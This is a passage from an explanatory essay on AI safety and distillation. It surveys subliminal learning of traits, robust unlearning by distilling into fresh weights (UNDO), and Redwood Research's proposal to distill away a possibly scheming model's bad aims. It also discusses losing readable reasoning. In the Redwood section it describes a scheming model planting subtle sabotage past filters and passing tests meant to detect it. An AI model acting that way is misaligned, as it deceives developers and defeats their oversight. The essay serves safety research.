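*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds subliminal learning only with low-rank training. It suggests that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activations that pushes it towards the trait. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so low-rank training can't be the whole explanation.

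A liking for wolves is also very different from an intention to deceive. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) studied misaligned teachers and harmless training data, and concludes that the teacher determines the direction in which the student's behaviour changes and the data determines how much it changes. For iterated amplification, the worrying case is one where a model has a hidden flaw, copies of it make up the team, and those copies then train a student that starts from the same weights.

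### Leaving a capability behind

Copying can also remove capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which is meant to remove a dangerous capability from a model while keeping its useful ones. Existing methods mostly teach the model not to show the capability, and a little further training can bring it back.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean and treated Korean as the unwanted capability. They trained an ideal model on English alone, then taught two students to imitate its outputs on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the ideal model almost perfectly. But when the researchers then trained the students on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one recovered its Korean quickly, while the other learned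 it about as slowly as the ideal model did. An experiment with arithmetic, which treated multiplication and division as unwanted, gave the same result.

This is direct evidence that two models can behave almost identically but differ in what they could easily learn to do. An overseer who compares only outputs would consider the two students equally safe.

A developer usually has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also suppressed the unwanted capability with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled the resulting model into a student that started with random weights. The student was again much slower to relearn the capability. In arithmetic, copying helped less when the unlearning method had also damaged the teacher's useful skills.

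Starting from random weights is expensive, so they developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. More damage makes the capability harder to recover, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

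The results were less clear on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. In a model with 2 billion parameters, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation to repair the model fully.

A fresh start seems to protect a student against capabilities that the teacher never shows, but not against tendencies that still affect the teacher's outputs. This would explain why some traits in the subliminal learning experiments reached students with different starting weights. Those teachers' outputs still carried traces of the preference, whereas the outputs of a teacher that has unlearned Korean contain little from which a student could learn it. A preference for one animal is also much simpler than a language.

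### Copying to remove misalignment

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using copying to remove bad aims. If a powerful model might be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers, they could train a weaker, trusted model on carefully chosen examples of its work. The hope is that the weaker model would learn the skills without the bad aims.

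This might work because the developer has more control over the examples than over the original training. For instance, the powerful model may have gained its skills on tasks where it often cheated the scoring, and the cheating may have taught it to scheme. The developer can then collect examples of its work on tasks where it rarely cheats and filter out the cheating that remains. Distilling the results of reinforcement learning also takes little compute, so the developer could try several versions.

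Redwood also gives ways this could fail:

- **Subtle sabotage gets through the filter.** The powerful model may plant flaws in safety research that neither people nor other models notice. If one in 1,000 of a million examples contains sabotage and the filter catches 95% of it, 50 bad examples remain.
- **The good examples reveal too much.** They may contain enough information about the powerful model for training to recreate a similar internal structure, including its bad aims. Subliminal learning is a small-scale example of a trait passing through harmless data.
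- **The cause is still there.** If training a capable model tends to produce schemers whatever the examples, the copy will become one too. Redwood calls this case potentially "basically hopeless".

For the first problem, Redwood suggests questioning the student during training. There may be a period when the student understands that an example contains sabotage but isn't yet inclined to lie about it. The developer could save the most suspicious examples until late in training to make that period easier to find.

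Redwood Research considers distillation techniques mildly to moderately promising and says their effectiveness is hard to judge. The unlearning experiments support the general idea, but the experimenters knew which capability to remove and could test for it. A developer who suspects scheming may have no reliable test, because a capable scheming model would try to pass it.

### When the reasons disappear

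A team that works through written messages leaves a record. If the refund team wrongly refuses a claim, staff can read that the delivery worker reported "signed for" but didn't mention the neighbour. They can then correct that step and check other claims for the same problem. An answer-only imitator outputs just "refuse". With four possible actions, that answer carries at most two bits of information, and the rest of the imitator's processing is in internal numbers that nobody at the shop can read.

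Asking the imitator for its reasons afterwards doesn't recover them. It would have to produce an explanation in a separate step, and training on final answers doesn't reward it for describing the earlier computation correctly. Christiano plans to solve this by training models to answer detailed questions about their actions. The FAQ says these answers aren't guaranteed to match the model's actual thinking, but that honesty is probably the easiest strategy because invented reasons tend to fail a thorough audit. That argument depends on the auditor having something to check the reasons against, and the FAQ lists making a model's thinking understandable as a major open problem.

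Trace distillation keeps the written reasoning, but the experiments with damaged traces suggest that this text may have little to do with how a model reaches its answer. A team's messages are somewhat better evidence of how it reaches a decision. If the coordinator never sees the delivery record, the record can affect the decision only through what the delivery worker writes. The messages still don't show why the worker chose those words or how the coordinator used them, and subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking text can carry information that a reader would miss.

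Faster ways of reasoning, such as exchanging stored numbers or looping a network's layers, could make even the slow system's reasoning unreadable. Redwood Research expects this hidden reasoning to also make distillation less efficient, because the inputs and outputs would show less of what the student has to learn.

The shop could keep its slow system for disputed cases. If a customer appeals a refusal, the shop can run the slow system on the same request and read its analysis. But that analysis would explain the slow system's decision, and the imitator might have refused the request for a different reason, such as the account being new.
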